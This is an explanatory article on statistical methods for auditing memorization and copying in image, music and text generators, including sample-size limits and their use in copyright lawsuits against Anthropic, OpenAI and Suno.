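If two of 99 controls score 0.8 or more, p = (2 + 1)/(99 + 1) = 0.03. The added 1 counts the suspect song itself, so 99 controls can never give a p-value below 0.01. The controls should resemble the suspect song in genre, length and how formulaic it is, and the auditor should generate the same number of outputs for each song. Otherwise a small p-value may only reflect a difference between the songs. The p-value is also not the probability that the model did not copy the song, which would depend on how common copying was to begin with.

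A permutation test checks whether a model's outputs resemble its training works more than they resemble similar works withheld from training. Suppose a developer picks three of six songs at random for training and withholds the rest. The outputs include near-copies of all three training songs and none of the others. If the model had copied nothing, the labels "training" and "withheld" would be arbitrary. There are 20 equally likely ways to choose three songs from six, and only one gives this result, so p = 1/20 = 0.05. With larger collections, a computer shuffles the labels many times and counts how often the shuffled result is at least as strong as the real one.

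Testing many works creates another problem. If an auditor tests 10,000 songs that the model did not copy and flags every p-value of 0.05 or less, about 500 will be false alarms. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the false-discovery rate, the expected share of flagged works that the model did not in fact copy. The auditor sorts the p-values of m works from smallest to largest, finds the largest rank k for which

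p₍ₖ₎ ≤ q × k/m,

and flags the first k works. Here q is the highest acceptable false-discovery rate. With ten works and q = 0.05, the limits are 0.005, 0.010, 0.015, 0.020 and so on. If the five smallest p-values are 0.001, 0.004, 0.012, 0.030 and 0.045, and the rest are above 0.05, the procedure flags three works. A simple cut-off of 0.05 would flag five. The 5% is an average over the flagged list, so it doesn't mean that each flagged work is 95% certain to be a copy.

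### Models that look like copiers but are not

Majhi and Bagchi (2026), in *The Null Is the Hard Part*, argue that similarity scores are easy to compute but that it is hard to know what they would be without copying. To test this, they trained 29 small image generators on between 50 and 50,000 tiny photographs and took 500 outputs from each. They counted an output as a copy if its distance from a training image was less than a quarter of the typical distance between neighbouring real images.

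Copying depended heavily on the size of the training set. A diffusion model trained on 100 images produced 483 copies in 500 outputs, one trained on 500 images produced 103, and one trained on 50,000 produced none. In all, four generators copied in at least a fifth of their outputs, and another 24 produced at most six copies each. The researchers set aside one borderline generator, which produced 24 copies.

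The older data-copying test, which Meehan and colleagues published in 2020, measures the distance from each output to the nearest training image, does the same for held-out images, and reports copying if the outputs are closer than the held-out images. But a model can get close to the training images just by producing very typical pictures. If a music generator wrote only average four-chord pop, its songs would be close to many training songs and just as close to many songs outside the training set.

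Majhi and Bagchi demonstrated the error with random points in ten dimensions. They drew training and held-out points from the same bell-shaped distribution. The "model" never saw the training points and drew from a narrower distribution. Its outputs were on average 1.77 units from the nearest training point, compared with 2.14 for the held-out points. The older test gave a p-value of about 4 × 10⁻²³, which wrongly indicated copying. A permutation test gave 0.91, because the outputs were just as close to the held-out points. Both tests detected copying when another model copied a fifth of its outputs.

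The next table shows the results for the trained generators. Where possible, the held-out images were a random sample from the same pool as the training images.

| Test | Copying models detected (of 4) | Non-copying models flagged (of 24) |
|---|---|---|
| Older data-copying test, as originally calibrated | 4 | 10 |
| Same statistic, permutation test | 4 | 5 |
| Share of outputs closest to a training image, permutation test | 4 | 7 |
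| Number of near-copies, permutation test | 4 | 0 |
| Recommended near-copy measure, permutation test | 4 | 1 |

The permutation test correctly raised the five and seven flags in the second and third rows, because some of these models did produce outputs slightly closer to their training images than to held-out ones. That is a sign of overfitting, but almost none of the outputs were copies. A test for copying has to count only very close matches, which also makes it more sensitive to copying. When the researchers replaced ten of a non-copying model's 500 outputs with copies, both near-copy measures detected them every time, while the share of outputs closest to a training image detected copies reliably only when there were about fifty.

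The paper's recommended measure counts the distinct training images that the outputs match at each distance below the near-copy cut-off, then adds up those counts. Its one false flag is about what chance would produce in 24 tests at the 5% level. The simple count did at least as well at the chosen cut-off. Its main disadvantage was that its decisions changed more often when the cut-off moved. Most auditors could reasonably start with the simple count.

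### Calibrating an audit of single images

An artist usually wants to know whether a model copied a particular picture. Majhi and Bagchi tested this on Stable Diffusion v1.4 with MemBench, a collection of prompts known to trigger memorized images. They could still retrieve 61 of the original images, which together had 1,826 prompts. They scored each original by its median similarity to the outputs from its prompts, measured with a copy-detection embedding.

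The first method ranked each original image against random images by similarity to the outputs generated from the original's caption. On 2,365 controls that the model had not memorized, this method produced 596 false discoveries. A caption describes its image, so the output resembles that image more than a random one even without copying. If the caption is "red bicycle against a brick wall", the output will look more like the original photograph than like a picture of a cat.

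Another natural method failed. The researchers built a null distribution by drawing outputs at random from many captions and taking their median. This removed the differences between captions, some of which consistently give outputs closer to their source than others. The resulting distribution was about three times too narrow, with a standard deviation of 0.016 instead of 0.050, and the audit flagged 47 of the 61 images.

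For the correct comparison, the researchers generated 12 outputs for each of 300 control captions and compared them with that caption's own source image. At a 5% false-discovery rate, the audit certified 36 of the 61 images as memorized. Each had to score higher than all but seven of the 300 controls. An adaptive version of the procedure, which first estimates how many candidates were not copied, certified 44. As a check, the researchers randomly split the controls 20,000 times, treating 61 as suspects and calibrating on the other 239. Only 0.01% of the splits led to any certification.

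MemBench's own rule flags an image if any output scores above 0.5. It flagged 39 images, 30 of which were among the audit's 36. The two lists differ partly because the audit is based on an image's typical output, while the rule is based on its best match. When Majhi and Bagchi calibrated the best match against the controls' best matches, using 12 outputs per image, the audit certified about 46 of the 61.

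The best match is a better statistic than the median for testing a claim that a model never reproduces its training data, because one clear copy in twelve outputs contradicts the claim. The median shows whether the model copies an image routinely. Neither statistic can rule out copying of the remaining images. As a group, the 25 images that the median audit did not certify as copied still scored slightly higher than the controls (p = 0.014), so the model may copy some of them faintly or occasionally.

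Memorization also persisted in related models. The median audit certified 30 images for RealisticVision 5.1, which a community developer built from a later version of Stable Diffusion, and 29 of them were among the original 36. The memorization probably carried over with the weights.

### Mitigations and copied templates

Developers can try to reduce copying by changing the prompt or the way the model processes it. Majhi and Bagchi tested the mitigations in MemBench and regenerated the controls under each one.

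| Mitigation | Certified by the median audit (of 61) | Flagged by MemBench's rule (of 61) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36 | 39 |
| Four random tokens added to the prompt | 11 | 22 |
| Four random numbers added to the prompt | 10 | 22 |
| Less attention to the trigger words | 6 | 17 |
| Adjusted numerical form of the prompt, benchmark setting | 0 | 21 |
| Same method, stronger setting | 0 | 9 |

Losing certification does not prove that copying decreased, so the researchers tested for a decrease directly. The median similarity of all 36 certified images fell under every mitigation, while the controls barely changed.

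The prompt adjustment made copying much rarer but did not eliminate it. At the benchmark setting, 73 of 1,811 outputs were above 0.5, down from 447, and 21 images still had at least one such output. Even so, a developer could truthfully report that the audit certified no images after the adjustment. An audit based on the best match would be the right way to count the remaining copies.

An audit can also miss copying by comparing outputs with the wrong image. Stable Diffusion 2 reproduces templates, which are layouts that many training images share. Majhi and Bagchi tested it with 197 prompts whose captions they had matched to 164 images, mostly product photographs of flooring. One group of 65 images showed the same room with different floors. When they compared each output only with the image matched to its caption, the audit did not certify any copying. But 1,184 of the 1,576 outputs closely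 matched at least one of the 164 images, and only 40 matched the image assigned to their caption.

The audit selected 189 of the 197 prompts when it compared each prompt's outputs with all the candidates. Because the controls were generic captions, an uncopied picture of a floor might also have scored higher than they did, so the 5% error rate is not guaranteed. The gap was large, however, with a median score of 0.72 for the prompts and no control above 0.16. A music audit could similarly miss copying if it compared an output only with the studio version of a song when the model had memorized a live recording.

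These methods require the training images and a list of candidates, and they can find copies only of works on that list. The permutation test is exact only if the works used in training were chosen at random, and there was no such random split for Stable Diffusion. The control images for Stable Diffusion also seem to have differed from the memorized ones, because the older statistic showed a difference even for outputs from control prompts. The single-image results come from one benchmark and three related models.

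The researchers did not test music, where results are harder to interpret. According to *Survey on the Evaluation of Generative Models in Music* (2025), automated plagiarism detection is unreliable for music, and there is no clear standard for how much a piece must be altered to count as new. *Whole-Song Hierarchical Generation of Symbolic Music Using Cascaded Diffusion Models* (2024) offers a small example of controls for a model that writes notes. The paper compares the generated pieces with unseen music and with the output of two "copy-bots", programs that deliberately copy training music.

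On one similarity measure, the bot that copied directly averaged 0.71 and the model averaged 0.65, with standard deviations of about 0.12 and 0.13. These scores overlap too much to tell whether any single piece is a copy. On another measure, the model scored slightly higher than the bot. It is therefore useful to test a detector on deliberate copies as well as on uncopied works.

### Overlap and completion in text

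For text, human writing seems an obvious baseline. Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, gave chatbots everyday requests such as travel posts, tutorials and film reviews. They measured the share of each answer made up of strings of at least 50 characters (about eight or nine words) that also appeared in ten terabytes of web text. The average share ranged from about 7% to 15%, depending on the model. For comparison, they collected stories, explanations and film reviews that people had posted after the models' training ended. At least half of the texts of each kind contained no such strings.

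The human average for film reviews was nevertheless above 7%, because some reviewers had plagiarised. Of 135 IMDb reviews with at least 80% overlap, 101 copied older reviews on the site and 21 copied reviews from other websites. A human baseline therefore isn't a null distribution for copying. The comparison may also partly reflect style, since people on discussion sites often write informally and a chatbot's more formal prose may contain more stock phrases.

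Some matching strings were distinctive, such as a fragment about microwave frequencies that appeared on only a handful of pages. Others were common phrases like "Just when we thought things couldn't get any worse". Longer matches are better evidence of copying, but only about 2.5% of answers contained a matching string of 100 characters, and about 0.01% contained one of 1,000.

Aerni and colleagues also ran a control in which they asked the same models for news articles about real events from before and after each model's training cut-off. They found almost twice as much overlap for the earlier events. If the later events are a fair control, roughly half the overlap in the articles about earlier events would have occurred without training on coverage of them. All the models date from 2024, so the percentages may not hold for current ones.

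A model can also complete a passage that its developer has removed from the training data. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, trained language models from scratch and looked for 50-token passages that the models could complete exactly from the first 25 tokens. The researchers then deleted every exact copy of those passages from the data and trained new models, which still completed up to about 40% of the deleted passages.

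The researchers found near-duplicates still in the data for every such passage they investigated. They then tried a much stricter filter, which removed any stretch of training text that shared five or more consecutive tokens with a target passage. The models still produced about 1% of the passages, mostly predictable patterns such as counting in Roman numerals. The researchers found no case in which a model creatively arrived at the same original text. The largest model had only 2.8 billion weights, so these findings may not hold for much larger ones.

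Liu and colleagues also showed that someone could deliberately use near-duplicates to teach a model a text. They took recent texts that the models had almost certainly never seen and created up to 2,000 altered versions of each by replacing tokens at random or changing the case of letters. After brief further training on these versions, several models could complete the original text, although no long run of its tokens appeared in the added data. Finding no exact copies of a work in the training data is therefore weak evidence that the model did not learn it.

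Common wording can also inflate a count of memorized passages. Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, compare how likely a continuation is after its own opening with how likely it is after random openings from the training data:

ratio = P(continuation | its own opening) / average P(continuation | random opening).

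Suppose "John Doe" has a probability of 0.3 after "The murder was committed by" and 0.1 after random openings, a ratio of only 3. If an unusual sentence has a probability of 0.3 after one opening and 0.000001 after random openings, the ratio is 300,000, which suggests that the model has memorized that sentence with that opening. In the largest models tested, between 55% and 90% of the passages that the usual method would call memorized failed this test.

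That share depends on where the researchers set the minimum ratio, and it doesn't mean that the models could have written most of these passages without seeing the words in training. For example, a standard licence notice might fail the test because it follows many different openings, even if the model learned it word for word.

### The famous-riff problem

The guitar riff that opens "Johnny B. Goode" is a harder case of this problem. The musicologist McBrearty points out in *Another Suno Case Without a "Song B" In It* (2026) that it occurs in covers, live versions, karaoke tracks, backing tracks and lesson videos as well as on the original record. The riff is the same in all of them, and a session guitarist can play it without having heard the record. If a music generator outputs the riff, coincidence is implausible, but comparing the notes cannot show which recording the model learned it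 from.

The riff in "Johnny B. Goode" may appear often in the training data and still not be free to use. Later covers make a model more likely to reproduce the riff, but they are not prior art. An auditor who used them as controls would get a high score from every one and might wrongly conclude that the match was ordinary. To test whether the riff was common before "Johnny B. Goode", a musicologist would have to search older songs.

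In principle, retraining could separate the sources. Counterfactual memorization compares models trained with and without a work x:

mem(x) = average score of models trained with x − average score of models trained without x.

The score might be how often a model produces the riff. *TRAP* (2026) explains that comparing models trained with and without x cancels out what they would learn about x from the rest of the data, leaving only the effect of including x.

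Suppose models trained on all the data produce the riff in 90 of 100 attempts. Models trained without the original recording produce it in 89, those trained without one of the covers still produce it in 90, and those trained without any version never do. Measured separately, the original accounts for one attempt in 100 and each cover for none, although together they account for all 90. A developer could use such figures to argue that the model had memorized no individual recording, even though it would still play the riff nine times in ten. The auditor should therefore remove all versions together. Liu and colleagues similarly suggest treating a group of similar passages as one unit.

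Outsiders can rarely run this experiment. *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that it requires both the training data and retraining without the target. To test 50 passages, Tiwari and colleagues had to train 50 comparison models, each with only 124 million weights, and repeat this for every random seed.

If an output reproduces the tone, timing and background noise of one recording as well as its notes, that recording is a likely source. A wrong note that occurs in only one cover of a song would point to that cover. If only the notes match, the auditor can say that the model reproduced the composition, but not which file it learned from. That may support a claim about the composition, but not one about a particular recording.

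An obscure song raises the opposite problem. McBrearty was writing about a proposed class action against Suno by Anthony Justice, an independent country musician. The complaint identified no output that sounded like Justice's songs. It relied on about a hundred outputs that allegedly imitated other people's songs, and on a remark by Suno's chief executive. On 20 August 2026 the judge let most of the case proceed, finding it plausible that a model able to replicate famous songs had also produced something substantially similar to Justice's.

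McBrearty objects that memorization depends on how often a song appears in the training data, and that an obscure song may appear only once or twice. The extraction studies found the same pattern, which makes copying of Justice's songs less likely but doesn't rule it out. A close match to one of his songs would be much easier to trace to its source than a close match to a famous riff.

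## How many outputs must be tested, and which ones

One clear copy refutes the claim that a model never reproduces its training data, however few outputs the auditor checked. If the auditor finds no copies, what they can conclude depends on how many outputs they checked, how they chose them, and how many copies the detector would have missed.

### What finding nothing proves

Suppose that a fraction c of a model's outputs are copies and that an auditor checks n independent outputs. The chance of finding no copies is (1 − c)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on the copying rate is the value of c that makes this chance 5%:

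(1 − c)ⁿ = 0.05, or n × ln(1 − c) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small c, ln(1 − c) is very close to −c, so the limit is

c ≈ 3/n.

An auditor who finds no copies in 300 outputs can rule out a copying rate above about 1%, because at any higher rate more than 95% of such audits would find at least one copy. To rule out a rate above one copy per million outputs, the auditor needs three million outputs without a copy.

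OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* describes a 2022 test of this kind on DALL·E 2, an image generator. Researchers generated images from 50,000 captions in the training data and ranked them by visual similarity to the corresponding training images. They inspected the closest pairs and found a few hundred true duplicates. Nearly all were simple vector graphics with many near-duplicates in the training data, such as the same clock showing different times.

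OpenAI then deleted near-duplicates, which removed almost a quarter of the dataset, and trained a new model. This time the researchers found no copies, even when they compared each of the 50,000 outputs with the whole training set.

With n = 50,000, the upper limit is 60 copies per million outputs. The result is good evidence that deduplication worked, because the second test would have found hundreds of copies at the earlier rate. But it can't show that OpenAI achieved its stated aim of a rate of zero.

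The test also covered only a small share of the hundreds of millions of training images. Suppose 200 million remained after deduplication, and the model copied 10,000 of them every time it received their captions. A random sample of 50,000 captions would miss all 10,000 about 8% of the time.

The 3/n limit assumes that the detector catches every copy. If it catches only a share r (its recall), detected copies appear at a rate of rc. Finding none then means that rc is at most about 3/n, so the limit becomes

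c ≈ 3/(nr).

In the test on MixAudio's outputs, the audio embedding CLAP found only one of 32 confirmed copies. A recall of 1/32 makes the limit 96/n, which is 32 times weaker than the limit of 3/n at perfect recall. The next table gives the limits in copies per million outputs.

| Outputs checked, with no copies found | Detector finds every copy | Detector finds half | Detector finds one in 32 |
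|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3,000 | 6,000 | 96,000 |
| 50,000 | 60 | 120 | 1,920 |
| 3 million | 1 | 2 | 32 |

OpenAI gave no recall for its image search, so the limit of 60 per million for DALL·E 2 is a best case that assumes the search found every copy. Correcting for recall could matter even more for music. The developers of Stable Audio 2 used CLAP to choose which outputs from 6,152 prompts to listen to, and heard no copies. If there was one output per prompt, the limit would be about 0.05% with a perfect detector and about 1.6% with one that found one copy in 32, though CLAP's recall on full recordings may be higher than that.

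Recall is an estimate. The best detector in the MixAudio test, musicDNA, found 29 of the 32 copies, or 91%, but a detector with a true recall of about 77% would find at least that many one time in twenty. A cautious auditor would use 77%, which gives a limit of 3.9/n.

Repeating the same prompts is also no substitute for trying new ones. If a tester picks 100 prompts at random, sends each one 500 times, and finds no copies in the 50,000 outputs, the test puts a tight limit on how often those prompts produce copies. But up to 3% of all other prompts could still produce a copy every time, because the tester tried only 100 different ones.

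### Three rates and the samples they need

People who disagree about how often a model copies may be talking about different rates.

| Rate | Suitable sample | Common mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Copies per output in ordinary use | A random sample of the service's usage logs | Sampling only certain dates or customers |
| Share of training works that a tester can extract | Works drawn at random from groups with different levels of duplication and fame, with equal effort for each work | Testing only famous works |
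| Copies per determined attempt | Targeted prompts for chosen works | Leaving out the failed attempts |

Suppose a chatbot has memorized 200 of the million songs in its training data. One conversation in 10,000 asks for the lyrics of one of those songs, and half of these requests produce a copy. The chatbot then produces copies in 50 of every million conversations, or 0.005%, and a tester can extract 0.02% of the songs. The developer could truthfully report a copying rate of 0.005% across all conversations, while a songwriter could truthfully report a rate of 50% across requests for memorized songs.

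Targeted prompts find copies much faster than usage logs do. A tester who requests the 200 songs should find a copy within a few attempts, whereas a random sample of conversations would need about 60,000 to have a 95% chance of including one. But the 50% success rate is not a usage rate. To convert it, the auditor has to multiply the copying rate for each type of prompt by that type's share of ordinary use:

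usage rate = Σ (share of ordinary prompts of this type × copies per prompt of this type).

Here the result is 1/10,000 × 0.5, or 50 per million, if no other type of conversation produces copies. The calculation works only if the tester's prompts resemble those that users write. An engineered prompt that no user would send has a weight close to zero.

To estimate the share of works that a tester can extract, an auditor has to sample works instead of conversations. A simple random sample is inefficient because repeated works are much more likely to be memorized, and the amount of repetition varies enormously. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues, in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, found one 61-word sentence more than 60,000 times in C4, a collection of web text used for training. The auditor can instead divide the works into groups, or strata, and sample each one separately.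 Here is an invented example with a million songs:

| Copies of the song in the training data | Songs in the group | Songs tested | Songs extracted | Estimated extractable songs in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 1,000 | 1,000 | 300 | 120 | 400 |
| 10 to 1,000 | 99,000 | 300 | 3 | 990 |
| Fewer than 10 | 900,000 | 300 | 0 | 0 |

An estimated 1,390 songs in the whole collection, or about 0.14%, are extractable. The test's raw success rate was 123 out of 900, or nearly 14%. That is about a hundred times too high for the whole collection, because the test deliberately included far more heavily repeated songs than a random sample would. A simple random sample of 900 songs would contain no extractable songs about 29% of the time.

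The zero in the last row is the weakest result in the table. Testing 300 songs gives an upper limit of 1%, or 9,000 of the 900,000 songs in that group. Most of the extractable songs could therefore be obscure ones that the test missed. The definition of "extractable" also needs to specify the number of attempts per song, since a song that doesn't appear in 1,000 attempts may still appear in a later one.

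Outsiders seldom know how often a song appears in the training data, but they can use its fame as a rough substitute, for example by counting streams, cover versions or web pages that print the lyrics. A list of the works used in training is just as hard to get, but lawsuits sometimes produce one. In their case against the music generator Suno, record labels used the audio-fingerprinting service Audible Magic to find their recordings in Suno's training data. According to Music Business Worldwide's *Why a fight over 61,000 recordings could shape the future*, they then asked to add 61,026 recordings to the original 560 and called the new figure "only a small fraction" of the matches. A random draw from all the matches would give an auditor a fair sample of the labels' recordings in the training data, unlike the original 560, which the labels chose for a lawsuit.

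### Five million conversations with Claude

Two American lawsuits have forced developers to open their usage logs, and both led to long arguments about sampling. In one, Concord Music Group and other music publishers are suing Anthropic over song lyrics in the training data and outputs of its chatbot, Claude. In March 2025, the magistrate judge ordered Anthropic to produce "a statistically significant sample" of prompts and outputs (Van Keulen, 2025). The records numbered in the hundreds of millions and covered six months around the start of the lawsuit in October 2023.

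The two sides could not agree on a sample size. They both used a standard formula for estimating how common something is:

n = Z²(1 − p) / (pE²).

Here p is the expected share of records with the feature of interest, and Z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. E is the relative margin of error, so an E of 25% means an estimate of 60 per million could be off by 15 in either direction. Concord Music Group and Anthropic's *Joint Discovery Submission Regarding Dispute as to Sampling Protocol* (2025) records that both sides accepted a p of 0.006% but disagreed about E.

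| Proposal | Relative margin of error | Records | Expected records with the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 25% | 1 million | 60 |
| Judge's order | About 11.3% | 5 million | 300 |
| Publishers | 5% | 24.5 million | 1,470 |

The parties were arguing about the figures in the last column. For rare events, the relative margin is close to 1.96 divided by the square root of the expected count, so an expected count of 300 gives a margin of about 11.3%. The total number of records matters only because it determines how many relevant records the sample is likely to contain.

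Enlarging a random sample is a poor way to find rare but important records. If there is a single such record among 500 million, a random sample of 24.5 million would include it only about 5% of the time, and a keyword search would be far more likely to find it. The publishers argued that a sample of a million could miss such records, including one they said showed Anthropic's founder using Claude to search for lyrics. Their better argument was that different types of prompt and output have different frequencies, so one assumed rate could not suit them all.

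Anthropic replied that the publishers had accused it of massive infringement but now treated requests for lyrics as if they were as rare as lightning strikes. Both descriptions could be true, because 0.006% of 500 million records is 30,000 requests.

*Order on Joint Discovery Submissions* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) settled the dispute in May. At the hearing, the experts had agreed that any margin between 10% and 25% would be statistically valid. The judge also struck out the paragraph in which Anthropic's expert defended the 25% margin, because Claude had formatted a citation in it and given a real article a false title and authors.

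Chen (2025) states in *Declaration of Olivia Chen in Support of Anthropic's Sampling Proposal* that the 0.006% was the expected share of users asking for lyrics, not the share of outputs that copied them. If the 5 million records contained no copies, the upper limit on the copying rate would be 0.6 per million records. But those records would probably include only about 300 requests for lyrics, so up to 1% of those requests could still produce a copy. If a tenth of the requests did produce copies, the sample would contain about 30, and the margin of error for the copying rate would be about 36% instead of 11.3%.

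The sampling dates also matter. The publishers proposed sampling from fixed days before and after they filed the lawsuit. Chen objected that weekdays differ from weekends, that Claude's user base was growing quickly, and that the publishers' own investigators might have been testing Claude around the filing date. The judge instead ordered two random samples of 2.5 million records each, one from the 27 days ending on the filing date and one from the following 156 days.

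Sampling equal numbers of records from before and after the lawsuit is a sensible way to compare Claude in the two periods, but it overrepresents the earlier period in the combined sample. Suppose the earlier period contained a tenth of all the records and had 100 copies per million records, while the later period had 20 per million. The combined sample would have 60 copies per million. The correct overall rate would be 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 20, or 28 per million.

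The parties also fought over failed prompts. The publishers had disclosed about 4,659 prompts and outputs that they relied on, and Anthropic wanted the rest. It argued that the successes would mean much less if each had taken hundreds of attempts. The judge refused the request in May because it was too broad and the undisclosed prompts revealed how the publishers' lawyers had approached their investigation. *Magistrate Judge van Keulen agrees with Anthropic* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2025) reports that by November she had ordered the publishers to disclose a total number of prompt-output pairs. Anthropic needed a total of this kind to calculate copies per attempt, because the successes alone can prove that Claude copied lyrics but not how easily it did so.

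A later order in the case combined random and targeted sampling. Anthropic must preserve 500 million randomly selected records, plus any others from the same period that contain certain terms, according to Mealey's *Anthropic Must Preserve More Than 500 Million Claude Prompts, Outputs, Judge Says* (2026). An auditor can use the random records to estimate how often ordinary users receive copied lyrics. The other records should contain many more copies per record, so simply pooling the two sets would make the estimate too high.

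### Twenty million conversations with ChatGPT

The New York Times and other news publishers are suing OpenAI in New York over their articles. OpenAI (2025) told the court that the publishers first proposed a sample of more than 1.4 billion ChatGPT conversations, then asked for 120 million, and finally accepted 20 million. The publishers chose the conversations themselves, but the list they chose from showed little more than dates and other basic details, so they could hardly have selected for copied text.

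OpenAI then objected to handing over the whole sample. The publishers themselves estimated that only 0.001% to 0.006% of conversations were likely to be relevant, or 200 to 1,200 of the 20 million. The rest were other people's private conversations, and OpenAI warned that removing names would not always keep the users anonymous. OpenAI's alternative, described in a letter to the court (OpenAI, 2025), was to find the potentially relevant conversations with methods such as matching n-grams (runs of consecutive words).

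On 7 November 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. She considered that removal and the court's confidentiality order enough to protect users, and pointed out that Anthropic had to produce its whole sample in the Concord case. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her order in January 2026. According to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*, he rejected OpenAI's privacy argument and its objection to Wang's refusal of its search proposal.

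Giving the publishers the full sample does reduce users' privacy, but if OpenAI alone had searched it, they would have seen only the conversations its detector flagged and could not have measured what share of the relevant ones it missed. With the full sample, they can run other detectors and compare the results. Reading a few thousand unflagged conversations at random would not be enough to estimate that share, because even 1,200 relevant conversations in 20 million is only about one in 17,000.

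PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026) reports that OpenAI's expert found 24 verbatim outputs in the sample. That is 1.2 per million conversations, with a 95% upper confidence limit of about 1.7 per million if the expert's method missed nothing. If the method caught only half the copies, the estimated rate would double to 2.4 per million.

This is the best evidence so far that ChatGPT rarely copied these publishers' articles verbatim in ordinary use, but it also refutes any claim that ChatGPT never did so. At 1.2 per million, a billion conversations would contain about 1,200 copies. If all 24 outputs came from conversations about the publishers' articles, and there were 200 to 1,200 such conversations, then 2% to 12% of them produced a verbatim copy.

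The sample also covers only December 2022 to November 2024 and excludes temporary chats, deleted chats and ChatGPT Enterprise chats, according to the law firm Anderson Kill. It therefore can't support a claim about the current service. A count of verbatim outputs also misses close paraphrases, which the publishers wanted to measure. In a motion for sanctions described in Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*, the publishers accused OpenAI of deleting conversation logs. If copies were more common in the missing logs than in the surviving ones, even a random sample of the surviving logs would give too low a rate.

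In March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs from before the company introduced a filter against regurgitated text (Bloomberg Law, *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit*, 2026). Those logs are better evidence of what the unfiltered service produced. An auditor should report the rates before and after the filter separately, because an average of the two would not be accurate for either version of the service.

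The New York case also includes a dispute about failed prompts. The Times's complaint included an exhibit of ChatGPT outputs that copied its articles, and Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Seeks NYT’s Prompts, Consultant Deposition in AI Lawsuit* (2026) describes OpenAI's request for the prompts and outputs behind it. The exhibit is consistent with the expert's 24 outputs because it can show what someone looking for copied articles was able to get, while the 24 outputs are an estimate of how often users received them.

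### From famous songs to an obscure catalogue

In Anthony Justice's class action against Suno, the plaintiffs tried to draw a conclusion about their own songs from a targeted sample of about a hundred outputs that resembled other people's songs. Suno argued that the plaintiffs had to identify outputs substantially similar to their own.

The judge, F. Dennis Saylor IV, disagreed in August 2026. He held that the law has no "categorical requirement" to produce the infringing work at this early stage, and that the plaintiffs only had to make its existence plausible. Loeb & Loeb's *Justice v. Suno, Inc* (2026) explains that he relied on the hundred outputs, the chief executive's remark that the model could replicate real artists' vocals and songs, and an allegation that Suno had built the model to generate music that mirrors its training songs.

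McBrearty accepts that Suno's model can reproduce songs but argues that memorization varies from song to song, so the court will eventually have to determine whether the model reproduces the songs at issue.

The objection is right about sampling. In the invented table of a million songs, we can't use the 40% success rate in the top row to estimate the rate in the bottom row, even if we test a hundred more famous songs. The problem is worse in a class action, where one set of examples may have to represent many catalogues that nobody has tested.

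But the judge only had to decide whether at least one similar output plausibly existed. If a generator copied the plaintiffs' songs once in every ten million outputs, it would have produced about ten copies in 100 million. The hundred examples make it more plausible that such copies exist because they are evidence that this model can reproduce songs, but they are not evidence of how many artists it copied or that Justice was one of them.

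The plaintiffs could get better evidence by sampling songs at random from the catalogues of all the artists in the class and making the same number of attempts on each. If they tested 300 songs and extracted none, up to 1% of the class's songs could still be extractable with that many attempts per song. For one of Justice's own songs, 3,000 attempts without a copy would mean that the same kind of prompt could still produce up to about one copy per 1,000 attempts, provided that the detector could identify copies.

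## The Munich judgment against Suno as a test of both methods

GEMA's second case in Munich, against the music generator Suno, was about melodies instead of lyrics. On 31 July 2026, LG München I (2026) held that versions 3.5 and 4 of Suno's model had memorized six well-known songs. The judges compared songs, as a forensic musicologist does, then drew a conclusion about a model's weights, as a machine-learning researcher does. The judgment was not final when issued. McBrearty (2026), in *The GEMA v Suno Verdict dropped today. So many questions*, reported the next day that Suno disagreed with the ruling and would consider its options, including an appeal.

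### Six songs and 338 prompts

Suno trained its model on millions of complete recordings. It did not dispute that these included the six songs, which it had copied from YouTube by getting around a technical barrier to downloading. The parties therefore did not have to argue about access, which took up much of the Sheeran case.

GEMA's staff and lawyers gave Suno each song's title, original lyrics and a short description of its style. They did not specify the melody, harmony, rhythm or arrangement. They entered each song's prompt between 4 and 176 times, and Suno returned two recordings each time.

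| Song | Style entered | Identical prompts | Recordings, at two per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Atemlos durch die Nacht" | Schlager (a German style of pop) | 176 | 352 |
| "Big in Japan" | 80s, Synth pop, male voices | 124 | 248 |
| "Daddy Cool" | 70s, Disco, Electronic, Soul, Funk | 14 | 28 |
| "Forever Young" | 80s, Synth pop, male voices | 12 | 24 |
| "Rasputin" | Disco, late 70s | 8 | 16 |
| "Mambo No. 5 (A Little Bit of...)", chorus only | Latino Pop | 4 | 8 |

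GEMA filed one recording per song. It told the court that it had picked the most striking example each time and that other outputs had also infringed, but it never filed those others.

### How the judges compared the music

On 9 March 2026 the judges played all six originals and all six outputs in open court. They also read musicologists' reports from both sides and worked from transcriptions, mostly those in a report for GEMA. Suno asked the court to appoint experts on whether the songs were original enough for protection, whether they were recognisable in the outputs, and whether the model had memorized them. The court refused all three requests.

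The court explained that recognisability depends legally on what an average listener hears, and that its judges were average listeners. That is a reasonable way to decide whether a song infringes, but a weaker reason for doing without an independent expert on memorization, because nobody can hear whether a melody came from a model's weights.

The comparison for "Forever Young", a 1984 ballad by the German band Alphaville, was one of the most detailed. The original is in C major. Its verse melody is a series of falling thirds (steps of three or four semitones): G–E, F–D, E–C and finally C–A. The phrase ends on A instead of the G a listener would expect, and the court called this ending a "melodic question mark". Suno's output has the same falling thirds and also stops on A. In the chorus, both melodies outline a C major chord over three successive bars, with G in the first, E in the second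 and C in the third.

The court also went through the differences, including these:

| Place | Original | Suno's output |
|---|---|---|
| Verse melody, bar 4 | – | Differs by one neighbouring note |
| Verse chord, bar 6 | D minor | A slightly blurred D major |
| Verse chords, bars 8 and 16 | A minor before G major | G major from the start of the bar |
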